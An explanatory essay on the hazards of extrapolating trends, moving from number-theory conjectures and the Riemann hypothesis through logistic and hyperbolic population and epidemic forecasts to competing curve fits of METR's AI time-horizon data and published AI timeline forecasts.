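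The waves depend on ln x, so the amount of evidence grows with ln x, not with the number of values checked. Extending the check from 10^10 to 10^19 multiplies the number of values by a billion but less than doubles the range of ln x. Littlewood's extra factor, ln(ln(ln x)), grows far more slowly than ln x.

| x | ln x | ln(ln(ln x)) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 23 | 1.14 |
| 10^19 | 44 | 1.33 |
| 1.4 × 10^316 | 728 | 1.89 |
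| 10^(2.3 × 10^8) | 530 million | 3.00 |

Faster computation helps very little in the search for a counterexample. In 2018 it took 7.5 months to compute every value of M(x) up to 10^16, and Hurst's 2026 program does it in 7.4 days. Using that thirtyfold speedup to check thirty times as many numbers would raise ln x from 36.8 to 40.2. Kim and Nguyen's upper bound for the first counterexample is ln x = 1.96 × 10^19.

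Mathematicians located the reversal near 10^316 without counting any primes. They used a computer to calculate how the waves combine there from a list of zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

### What the Riemann hypothesis settles

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein, co-author of the 1994 estimate, repeated the checks and found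 no errors.

Several results no longer need an assumption:

- Skewes's 1933 bound is now a theorem, although better bounds replaced it long ago.
- The gap between π(x) and li(x), measured from 2, is less than √x × ln x ÷ 8π for every x from 2,657 onward. At ten billion this allows an error of about 92,000, while the actual error is about 3,100.
- M(x) eventually stays below any power of x with an exponent above 1/2. Mertens was therefore wrong about √x itself, but only by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of x.

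Littlewood's theorem does not depend on the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis were false, a zero with real part above 1/2 would produce an oscillation that grows faster than √x, which would make reversals easier to prove. The upper bound near 10^316 for the first reversal does not depend on the hypothesis either, because Lehman's method needs only the zeros up to a height that computers have checked. The disproofs of the Mertens and Pólya conjectures also do not assume it.

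Rubinstein and Sarnak's figure still depends on linear independence of the zeros. Linear independence would mean, among other things, that no zero repeats, which the Riemann hypothesis doesn't guarantee. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, shows that at least 67.25% of the zeros do not repeat. The direct evidence for linear independence is another check over a limited range. Kim and Nguyen cite a 2015 search that ruled out any relation among 500 of the zeros with multipliers up to 4,976.

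### Most checked patterns hold

These failures are famous because they are unusual. Most false patterns fail at small numbers, and mathematicians discard them before anyone names them. Holding for every number up to 10^16 is real evidence for a rule, and many such rules turn out to be true. The Riemann hypothesis is an example. By 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had checked it for about 12 trillion zeros without finding an exception, and the 2026 proof shows that there are none.

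Theoretical work made the Mertens and Pólya conjectures doubtful while every published table still agreed with them. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that either conjecture would imply infinitely many exact relations among the heights of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which nobody had a reason to expect. Haselgrove disproved Pólya's conjecture in 1958, and Odlyzko and te Riele disproved Mertens's in 1985.

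## Why early growth does not reveal a ceiling

Epidemics run out of people to infect and populations run short of land, so forecasters often fit growth with a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling. They usually most want to know where that ceiling is, but the early part of the curve contains almost no information about it. Forecasters have fitted ceilings that the real quantity soon passed, and have also fitted curves with no ceiling to growth that was about to slow.

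### The gap between a logistic curve and its exponential

Write the logistic curve as

y = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where t is time, L the ceiling, k the early growth rate and m the halfway point. Long before m, the term e^(−k(t − m)) is much larger than 1, and dropping the 1 leaves the early exponential:

E = L × e^(k(t − m))

1. Write u for e^(k(t − m)). Then E = L × u and y = L × u ÷ (1 + u).
2. Dividing gives y ÷ E = 1 ÷ (1 + u) and y ÷ L = u ÷ (1 + u).
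3. These two fractions add up to 1, so y ÷ E = 1 − y ÷ L.

A logistic curve falls below the exponential it follows early on by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling the shortfall is 1%, and at 10% it is 10%. If measurements are typically off by 10%, the shortfall is smaller than the typical error in a single measurement until the curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling.

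In practice the shortfall is even harder to see, because the analyst doesn't know E and has to fit an exponential to the same measurements. Suppose a quantity with a ceiling of 1,000 almost doubles every year and reaches 100 in year 7. The table compares its exact values with an exponential fitted to years 0 to 7 by least squares on the logarithms.

| Year | Logistic curve, ceiling 1,000 | Fitted exponential |
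|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 13.7 | 13.4 |
| 6 | 52.6 | 52.4 |
| 7 | 100 | 103 |
| 10 | 471 | 797 |
| 14 | 934 | 12,111 |

Up to year 7, the exponential and the curve with a ceiling never differ by more than 3.5%, because a slightly lower growth rate lets the exponential match most of the slowdown caused by the ceiling. By year 14, the exponential is 13 times too high.

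Averaging many measurements would eventually reveal the bend. With 10% noise, the bend would exceed two standard errors after about 16 independent measurements in each of the eight years. Errors that drift from year to year would not average out.

The British statistician George Udny Yule described the problem in a 1925 address, reprinted in part in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997). Yule called the early stages of a logistic "sensibly the same" as an exponential. He also stressed that a logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls linearly as the population rises, reaching zero at the ceiling. This suggests looking for the ceiling in the growth rate, but noise affects the growth rate even more than the measurements themselves. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has dropped by a tenth, but a rate calculated from two successive measurements in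 the example above would typically be off by about a fifth.

This assumes that the true curve is exactly logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that real growth often does not follow a logistic curve exactly. They construct S-shaped curves that are purely exponential until they reach half the ceiling. Below that point, even unlimited perfect measurements give no information about the ceiling.

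### Ceilings that come out too low

An analyst who is sure that growth must stop may fit a logistic curve anyway. A logistic curve has three parameters, so three exact measurements determine it. In the example, the values for years 3, 5 and 7 are 6.9, 27.0 and 100, and the logistic curve through them has the correct ceiling of 1,000. If the last measurement is 10% low, at 90, the fitted ceiling drops to 339. If it is 10% high, at 110, no logistic curve passes through the three points, because they now rise faster than an exponential.

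A reading that is too low produces a fit with a ceiling that is much too low, while a reading that is too high produces a fit with no ceiling. An analyst who reports only the fits that have a ceiling will therefore tend to report ceilings that are too low.

Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level and the turning point close to the present. They recommend treating an early fitted ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets strong resistance from the start. One of their examples is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have kept predicting an imminent peak, but production has continued to rise.

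### Pearl and Reed's ceiling for the United States

In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University fitted a logistic curve to the 13 US census counts from 1790 to 1910. Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, assumed that a population in a limited area grows in proportion to its size and to the land's unused capacity to support more people. That assumption leads directly to a logistic curve. As Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, later wrote it, the curve is

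y = 197.27 ÷ (1 + 67.32 × e^(−0.0313x))

where y is the population in millions and x is the number of years since 1780. It passes exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910 and is within 3.3% of the other ten. The ceiling of about 197 million is a little more than twice the last count, 92 million, which is where Sandberg and colleagues would expect an early fit to put it.

The forecast for 1930, twenty years beyond the data, was within 0.3% of the census, but the forecast for 1940 was 3.7% too high. Pearl and colleagues then fitted a new curve to all 16 counts. They could not tell whether the 1940 gap was a temporary fluctuation or the start of a different trend, and they hoped to find out after the 1950 census. All figures in the table are in millions, and the later counts come from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*.

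| Year | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 | Census count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 106.1 | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 120.1 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |
| Ceiling | 197.3 | 184.0 | |

The new curve was fitted to three more counts and matched the 16 counts better, with a typical error of 0.88 million against 1.37 million. But it lowered the ceiling to 184 million, and its forecasts from 1950 onward were worse than the old curve's. The population passed both ceilings during the 1960s. The counts from 1950 on include Alaska and Hawaii, which together had only about a million people in 1970. The Census Bureau estimate in Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026) puts the population in July 2026 at 342.6 million,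 74% above Pearl and Reed's original ceiling. A logistic curve that Texas A&M University fitted to the counts up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million.

Births were low during the Depression of the 1930s and rose sharply after the Second World War. Pearl and Reed had allowed for such changes. They expected a population to stay on its curve only if no "cataclysmic alteration" of its economic, social or natural conditions occurred, and said it would follow a new curve if one did. This condition protects the theory from failed forecasts, but it doesn't help someone in 1940 planning for 1970, who can't know whether conditions are about to change. Yule thought that a farming country that industrializes might move from one logistic curve to another. The ceiling would then move too, and a curve fitted to past growth would give at best the limit for past conditions.

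### Von Foerster's infinite population

Yule had also noted that a population whose percentage growth rate keeps rising cannot be following a single logistic curve. World population was growing this way in 1960. In *Doomsday* (1960), Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois proposed a curve that goes to infinity instead. They accepted that crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a bottle, but argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming its problems and grow faster.

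In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population N, so the number of people added each year is proportional to N². In this hyperbolic form, 1 ÷ N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite.

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted a slightly more general version by least squares:

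N = 1.79 × 10^11 ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%, over a period in which the population grew more than tenfold. The critical date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The authors added that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. So a fit that stopped at any of those points would have given roughly the same answer, which made the formula look even more reliable.

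Extended backward, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The authors treated this warning as a joke.

Extended forward, the formula gives a world population of 47 billion at the start of 2023. The Census Bureau estimates that the population reached 8 billion that year. The formula gives 205 billion at the start of 2026 and infinity in the middle of that November. The world had about 8.2 billion people on 13 November 2026, based on the Census Bureau's projection for July, which Tulsa Today reports.

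The paper wrongly assumed that the growth rate would keep rising with population. According to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. Birth rates then fell as the population rose. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

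The failure took about thirty years to show in the total population, so anyone who checked only the total would have seen the formula do well for three decades after its main assumption had stopped holding. In the formula, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.5% in 1960 and reaches 2% only in 1977. The real rate was already a little over 2% in the early 1960s, so the population rose above the curve and stayed there while growth slowed. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper and its doomsday, while SciTechDaily puts the start of the lag at about 1993.

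The exact day was partly a joke. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, von Foerster reportedly chose his own birthday. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but with a margin of 5.5 years the day means nothing. The historian Alan MacEachern, who studied von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never said publicly whether the article was a warning or a satire. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe in an infinite population and used the equation to get attention. The article did have a serious purpose, and it ends by proposing that humanity roughly halve its birth rate, which is about what happened.

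### The peak of an epidemic

The same problem is urgent in epidemics, because hospitals need to know within weeks when cases will peak. In *Predictability*, published in *PNAS*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded that no one can forecast the peak and end of an epidemic while it is still growing.

They started from the standard model, in which infected people pass the disease to susceptible people and then recover or die, and added confinement. Susceptible people go into confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Suppose each infected person would infect R others at the start. Once confinement has settled in, that number becomes

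R × p ÷ (p + q)

If a lockdown brings the average number of people each infected person passes the disease to below 1, the epidemic shrinks. If the number stays above 1, the epidemic keeps growing exponentially at a lower rate until it runs out of people to infect. Either way, the curve of cases bends downward after the lockdown begins, so the bend doesn't show whether a peak is coming.

Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spain's COVID-19 cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model matched the data well, but so did parameter sets that led to different outcomes. The epidemic peaked under the existing lockdown in only 26% of them and merely slowed in the other 74%. The real peak, around 18 April, doesn't prove that 26% was too low, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

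The forecast of when the outbreak would end was hardly better. With data up to 9 May, three weeks past the peak, estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months. Actual cases moved away from the most likely forecast after about two weeks.

The researchers also generated error-free data from the model, with parameters that let the epidemic escape control. Fitting the growth phase still produced a wide range of possible futures and a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control. They conclude that better data would not remove the uncertainty. This goes a little too far, since their fitting method allowed for noise even when there was none. But the exercise does show that tiny uncertainties in the parameters grow into very large ones in the forecast.

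Every logistic curve levels off, so fitting one to a slowing epidemic rules out the possibility that mattered most in Spain, that the epidemic would slow without stopping. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that used a logistic model with more sophisticated methods and forecast 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 the number of cases was at least ten times as high.

### What could have helped

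A known limit narrows the possibilities, since a disease cannot infect more people than exist and a test score cannot exceed 100%. But a forecast can be badly wrong long before it reaches the limit. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts that demographers objected to von Foerster's equation because a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. In the formula, each doubling takes about half the time left, so the doubling time drops below nine months only in 2025, when the predicted population is already about 120 billion. The objection therefore rules out an infinite population but does not correct the forecasts for earlier years.

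Knowing the mechanism should help more, and Sandberg and colleagues tested a simple case. They took five noisy measurements from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling, repeating this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 without the true growth rate and 1.04 with it. This improvement is weaker evidence than it looks because they started by assuming that any ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, so an analyst with no measurements would have estimated 1, the middle of that range.

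A proposed mechanism also needs evidence beyond a good fit. Pearl and Reed assumed that a population's percentage growth rate falls as the population gets larger, von Foerster and colleagues assumed that it rises, and both assumptions produced good fits. Birth and death rates would have tested von Foerster's assumption directly, decades before the total population did. Analysts have since fitted both logistic and hyperbolic curves to AI results.

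Estimates of a ceiling are most reliable when the data extend past the curve's turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of SARS in Toronto in 2003, estimated the final size of the second wave from successively longer stretches of data. The wave's turning point was 24 May. The estimate was 223 cases with data up to 25 May and 271 with four more days of data, and from early June it settled near 249. The study could detect turning points only 5 to 10 days after they had happened. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, on Zika in Brazil, likewise found that estimates of final size stabilized once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

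Both outbreaks stayed on the same curve after the bend, but growth does not always do so. Pearl and Reed's curve put the turning point of US population growth in 1914. In 1940, with 26 years of data from after that point, they fitted a ceiling that was too low by more than 150 million people. World population is well past its fastest percentage growth, but forecasters still disagree about when it will peak. Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, extends a curve fitted to data up to 2023 and gets a peak around 2030. The Census Bureau, which projects births, deaths and migration country by country, expects the peak in 2092.

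## Rival curves through the time-horizon data

In March 2025 METR fitted an exponential to its time-horizon data and reported a doubling time of about seven months. Several analysts have since fitted other curves to the same data. One levels off at a few hours, others bend upward, and one reaches infinity on a specific date. Most of these curves have now been tested against AI models released after they were fitted.

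### METR's exponential and its changing speed

A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the horizon might have doubled every four months in 2024, but that estimate was based on only about six models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period hardly changed, at 196.5 days, but for models from 2023 onward it was 130.8 days. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the November 2026 update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year.

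An exponential has a constant doubling time, so if the doubling time falls from seven months to under four, no single exponential describes the whole record. Analysts usually fit the recent years separately, but this means they choose where to split the record after seeing the results.

Errors in the task lengths explain little of the change. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them all by a factor of 2.3 in either direction without changing the slope. The slope could change if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because their times would make those tasks look easier than they are. METR has not released the data needed to check this.

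The newest points, which show whether the curve is bending, also move most when the method changes. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones.

### Four shapes with nearly the same score

Early in 2026, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI researchers write, reanalyzed METR's results using Bayesian methods. Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter and narrows it using the data, so it produces a spread of possible curves.

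The reanalysis combines METR's two stages of curve fitting into one, using a method from educational testing. The method gives each student an ability and each exam question a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. A task's expected difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people, but tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

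The analyst then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time:

- **Linear.** Ability rises by the same amount each year, so the horizon in hours grows exponentially, as in METR's fit.
- **Quadratic.** A squared term lets the growth speed up.
- **Power law.** The curve can bend either way, but in practice it bent upward.
- **Saturating.** Ability levels off.

The first of two scores used to compare the curves is the expected log predictive density. For each result, it estimates the probability the model would have given that result if it had been left out of the fit. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and higher is better. The best and worst curves were about 6 points apart, which over thousands of results is a difference of a fraction of a percent in the probability given to a typical result.

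The other measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Perfect predictions score 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. All four shapes scored 0.067, the same as a forecaster who always gave 74% to the outcome that occurred.

These scores are a weak test of the growth curve because the method lets each AI model sit above or below the trend. If one of GPT-5.2's results is left out, its other results still determine its estimated ability almost completely, whichever growth curve is fitted. The scores therefore mostly measure how well the method handles tasks. Comparing the four shapes properly would require fitting them without the newest models, then testing their predictions on those models.

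The curves differ far more in their forecasts than in how well they fit the data. The saturating curve almost never reaches month-long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists GPT-5.2, the last model in the data, at about 5.9 hours. A straight line on a log scale from there, with a four-month doubling time, reaches 167 hours, or one working month, around July 2027. The two curves that bend upward get there sooner.

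The gap widens for longer tasks. The analyst estimated when AI models will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person 125 years. An equal mix of the two upward-bending curves gives an average date of April 2031, and the straight line gives a date about 1.7 years later. A more lenient definition of 80% success made horizons roughly ten times longer but moved the April 2031 date only 0.9 years earlier, to June 2030, which is a smaller change than the one from switching between straight and bent lines.

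A METR researcher replied that the reanalysis had used only the newer task suite, and that some of the shapes would fit badly if it included models back to 2019. The analyst added the older models, and the four scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other. But the longer record has a visible kink around 2024, which is hard to fit with a single smooth curve.

### A logistic curve past its turning point

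*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) challenges the exponential fit to METR's time horizons. It fits a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, falls on 6 June 2025, five months before the last model in the data. The mean squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

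That comparison depends on the scale used to measure the errors. METR fitted its line to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimize errors in minutes, then compared both curves in minutes.

Fitting a curve by squared error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the longest horizons. GPT-5's horizon is 137 minutes, so a curve that misses it by 10% is off by 13.7 minutes and adds 188 to the sum of squares. GPT-2's horizon is 2 seconds, and a 10% miss there adds about 0.00001. The same percentage miss therefore counts about 17 million times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-2, whereas on a logarithmic scale the two misses count equally.

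A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection, so the published curve's ceiling can be estimated from its inflection date, 6 June 2025. METR estimated 39 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 137 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The logistic curve that passes through both estimates and has its inflection on 6 June is at 109 minutes on that date, so its ceiling is about 218 minutes, or 3.6 hours. The published curve typically misses the data by only about 5 minutes, so its ceiling must be similar. Even if all its error fell on GPT-5, its ceiling could not exceed 5.2 hours.

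For earlier models, a logistic curve with a 3.6-hour ceiling gives horizons that are far too short. It puts GPT-4's horizon at about 15 seconds, while Lee gives METR's estimate as 4 minutes, and it puts GPT-2's at less than a thousandth of a second. These errors are very large as ratios, but they hardly affect the sum of squared errors when it is calculated in minutes.

METR does not fit a logistic curve, because early growth constrains the ceiling so weakly that small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes". Kwa and colleagues had tried a logistic in their 2025 paper and found an inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues used a similar formula with a few more models and found an inflection in the recent past.

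The paper also proposes an explanation for the slowdown. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two components, each following its own logistic curve: the abilities of the base model, and the gains from training it to reason step by step before answering. The product of several such curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first. Growth slows each time a component levels off, and stops once the last one has. On this account, scaling up data and model size drove the early growth, and reasoning took over when those gains ran out. Continued exponential growth would then need further breakthroughs of the same size.

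The two-component model, fitted to METR's results, has inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The second date is exactly a year after the single curve's inflection point. The two-component model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

Ge and colleagues call their comparison of the curves unfair because they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, their models have more parameters than METR's, and the methods minimize different errors. They also acknowledge that they have not tested the assumption that the components multiply. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are. Their paper does show that, but the forecast of a plateau is equally fragile.

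### The hyperbolic fit and its correction

A similar mismatch between scales had already made the opposite forecast look good. In 2025, after METR published GPT-5's horizon, a LessWrong post argued that the horizons were heading for a singularity in the near future. It fitted the kind of hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues had drawn through world population:

H = A ÷ (T − t)^q

Here H is the horizon, T is the date on which it becomes infinite, and q sets how abruptly it rises. With q = 2, the curve's total squared error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for an exponential.

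Another LessWrong user checked the code and found that the post had fitted the hyperbola directly to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and then compared both by their errors in the horizons themselves. When the exponential was also fitted directly to the horizons, its error was 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The hyperbola was also much worse when both curves were fitted to the logarithms. The post's author accepted the correction and edited the post.

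The same reply also reports fits for two more curves. A double exponential, whose growth rate grows exponentially, looked almost identical to the plain exponential over the past data and had nearly the same error, but forecasts much faster growth. An S-shaped curve with an extra parameter had a lower error and forecasts much slower growth. The correction removed one bad argument for a singularity but didn't show that the exponential was right.

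The logarithmic scale is the better choice for these data because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its length. A fit that minimizes squared error in minutes treats Claude Opus 4.6's very uncertain estimate as if it were as exact as GPT-2's 2 seconds. But a logarithmic fit gives GPT-2 as much weight as the newest model, even though a 2019 result on tasks of a few seconds may reveal little about growth in 2026.

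### What the next models did

To test the curves on later models, the table extends three of them from GPT-5's horizon of 2.3 hours in August 2025: METR's original seven-month doubling, the faster four-month doubling, and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 3.6 hours. The measured column uses the Opus and GPT-5.2 figures in Metavert and counts a work week as 40 hours. All entries are in hours.

| Model | METR's estimate | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Logistic |
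|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (by November 2026) | about 40 | 10 | 33 | 3.6 |

The logistic curve was already wrong when Ge and colleagues' preprint appeared. Almost seven weeks earlier, on 19 December 2025, METR had published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 that was above the curve's ceiling of 3.6 hours. By November 2026 the best horizon was about eleven times that ceiling. The two-component model was also too low. It followed METR's exponential until July 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that exponential in February.

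METR's original seven-month doubling time was also too slow, and its forecast was about four times too low after 15 months. The four-month doubling time gave the most accurate forecast. METR had suggested it in July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, so it wasn't chosen only in hindsight, although nobody then had a firm reason to prefer it to seven months.

Part of the gap comes from a change of scale. Lee puts GPT-5's horizon at about 3 hours on the suite METR introduced in January 2026. Starting from 3 hours instead of 2.3 raises the two exponential columns by about a third. The four-month rate then gives 44 hours for November and the seven-month rate gives 14, so the ranking of the curves does not change. METR changed the suite again for the November update, so 40 hours is a rough figure.

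### Forecasts with dates

Besides their central date of mid-2029, Kwa and colleagues forecast in 2025 that AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. That deadline, March 2030, is more than three years away, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but progress so far is ahead of the trend. Starting from o1 in December 2024, a seven-month doubling time reaches a 40-hour work week around May 2028. METR reported a model at about that level in November 2026, about eighteen months early. Getting from 40 hours to a work month of 167 hours takes just over two more doublings. The forecast would fail only if the doubling time averaged more than 19 months from now on, over five times the current one.

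Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a more precise prediction on 14 January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth seemed faster. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026.

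The forecast changed mainly because of Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra did not take its 12-hour time-horizon estimate literally, but noted that the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

In late November the longest reported horizon was about 40 hours, at the top of Cotra's January range and well short of the March figure. A model measured in December could still change the result, but going from 40 hours to 100 takes another 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the current rate. The starting point explains much of the overshoot. Up to METR's November report, the horizon doubled every four months since GPT-5.2, but every five and a half months since Claude Opus 4.6. Either Opus 4.6 was unusually far ahead of the trend or its estimate was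 too high. Lee had raised the second possibility in April, when some readers took the result as a sign of acceleration.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has revised its dates in both directions. The scenario had AI automating coding in 2027. In December 2025 the group's modelled date moved into the 2030s, and the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, personally estimated around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that to about 75%.

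The dates then moved earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, while two colleagues gave January 2029 and January 2030. All three used the same model and the same METR data, but their dates differed by up to more than two years.

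*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) named two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons: nobody knows which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people strongly disagree about how far the trend should bend upward. The update added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up AI gives their programmers. All three measures produced similar dates.

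*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Its main evidence was an investigation of Anthropic by METR, which found that the company's benchmark scores had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which gives a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI.

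That result exposed a failure of the group's own model. Less than three months earlier, even the version used by the author who expected the fastest progress had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

They then kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February 2027 forecast can't be checked yet, and it needs caution because it comes from the model's least likely runs and because METR said it would not be surprised by a true overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The simpler extrapolations are not fully independent of one another either, since most extend the past year's faster progress at Anthropic.

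### For and against extending the line

Simple extrapolation has so far predicted better than a fitted plateau. METR's original line was too low, but by much less than the logistic curve, and the recent four-month doubling time predicted more than a year of results fairly well. An exponential has only two parameters, so noise in the last few points cannot bend it up or down. Over one or two doublings, most smooth curves that match the recent slope are close to an exponential. METR also found similar trends outside software, in tasks such as answering scientific questions and operating a computer, although it warned that individual benchmarks are noisy.

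The same record shows why extending the line over longer periods is risky. A seven-month doubling time fitted six years of data closely, but its forecast was about four times too low 15 months after GPT-5. From a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027. Even a return to doubling every seven months would reach them in early 2028, more than a year before METR's central date. An exponential also leaves out processes that might speed growth up or stop it.

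Cotra suggests one reason horizons might grow faster than exponentially: most month-long projects don't need one person to hold everything in mind and can be split into shorter pieces. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of almost any length, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly may itself take two months, but horizons would still grow faster than exponentially if it worked in part.

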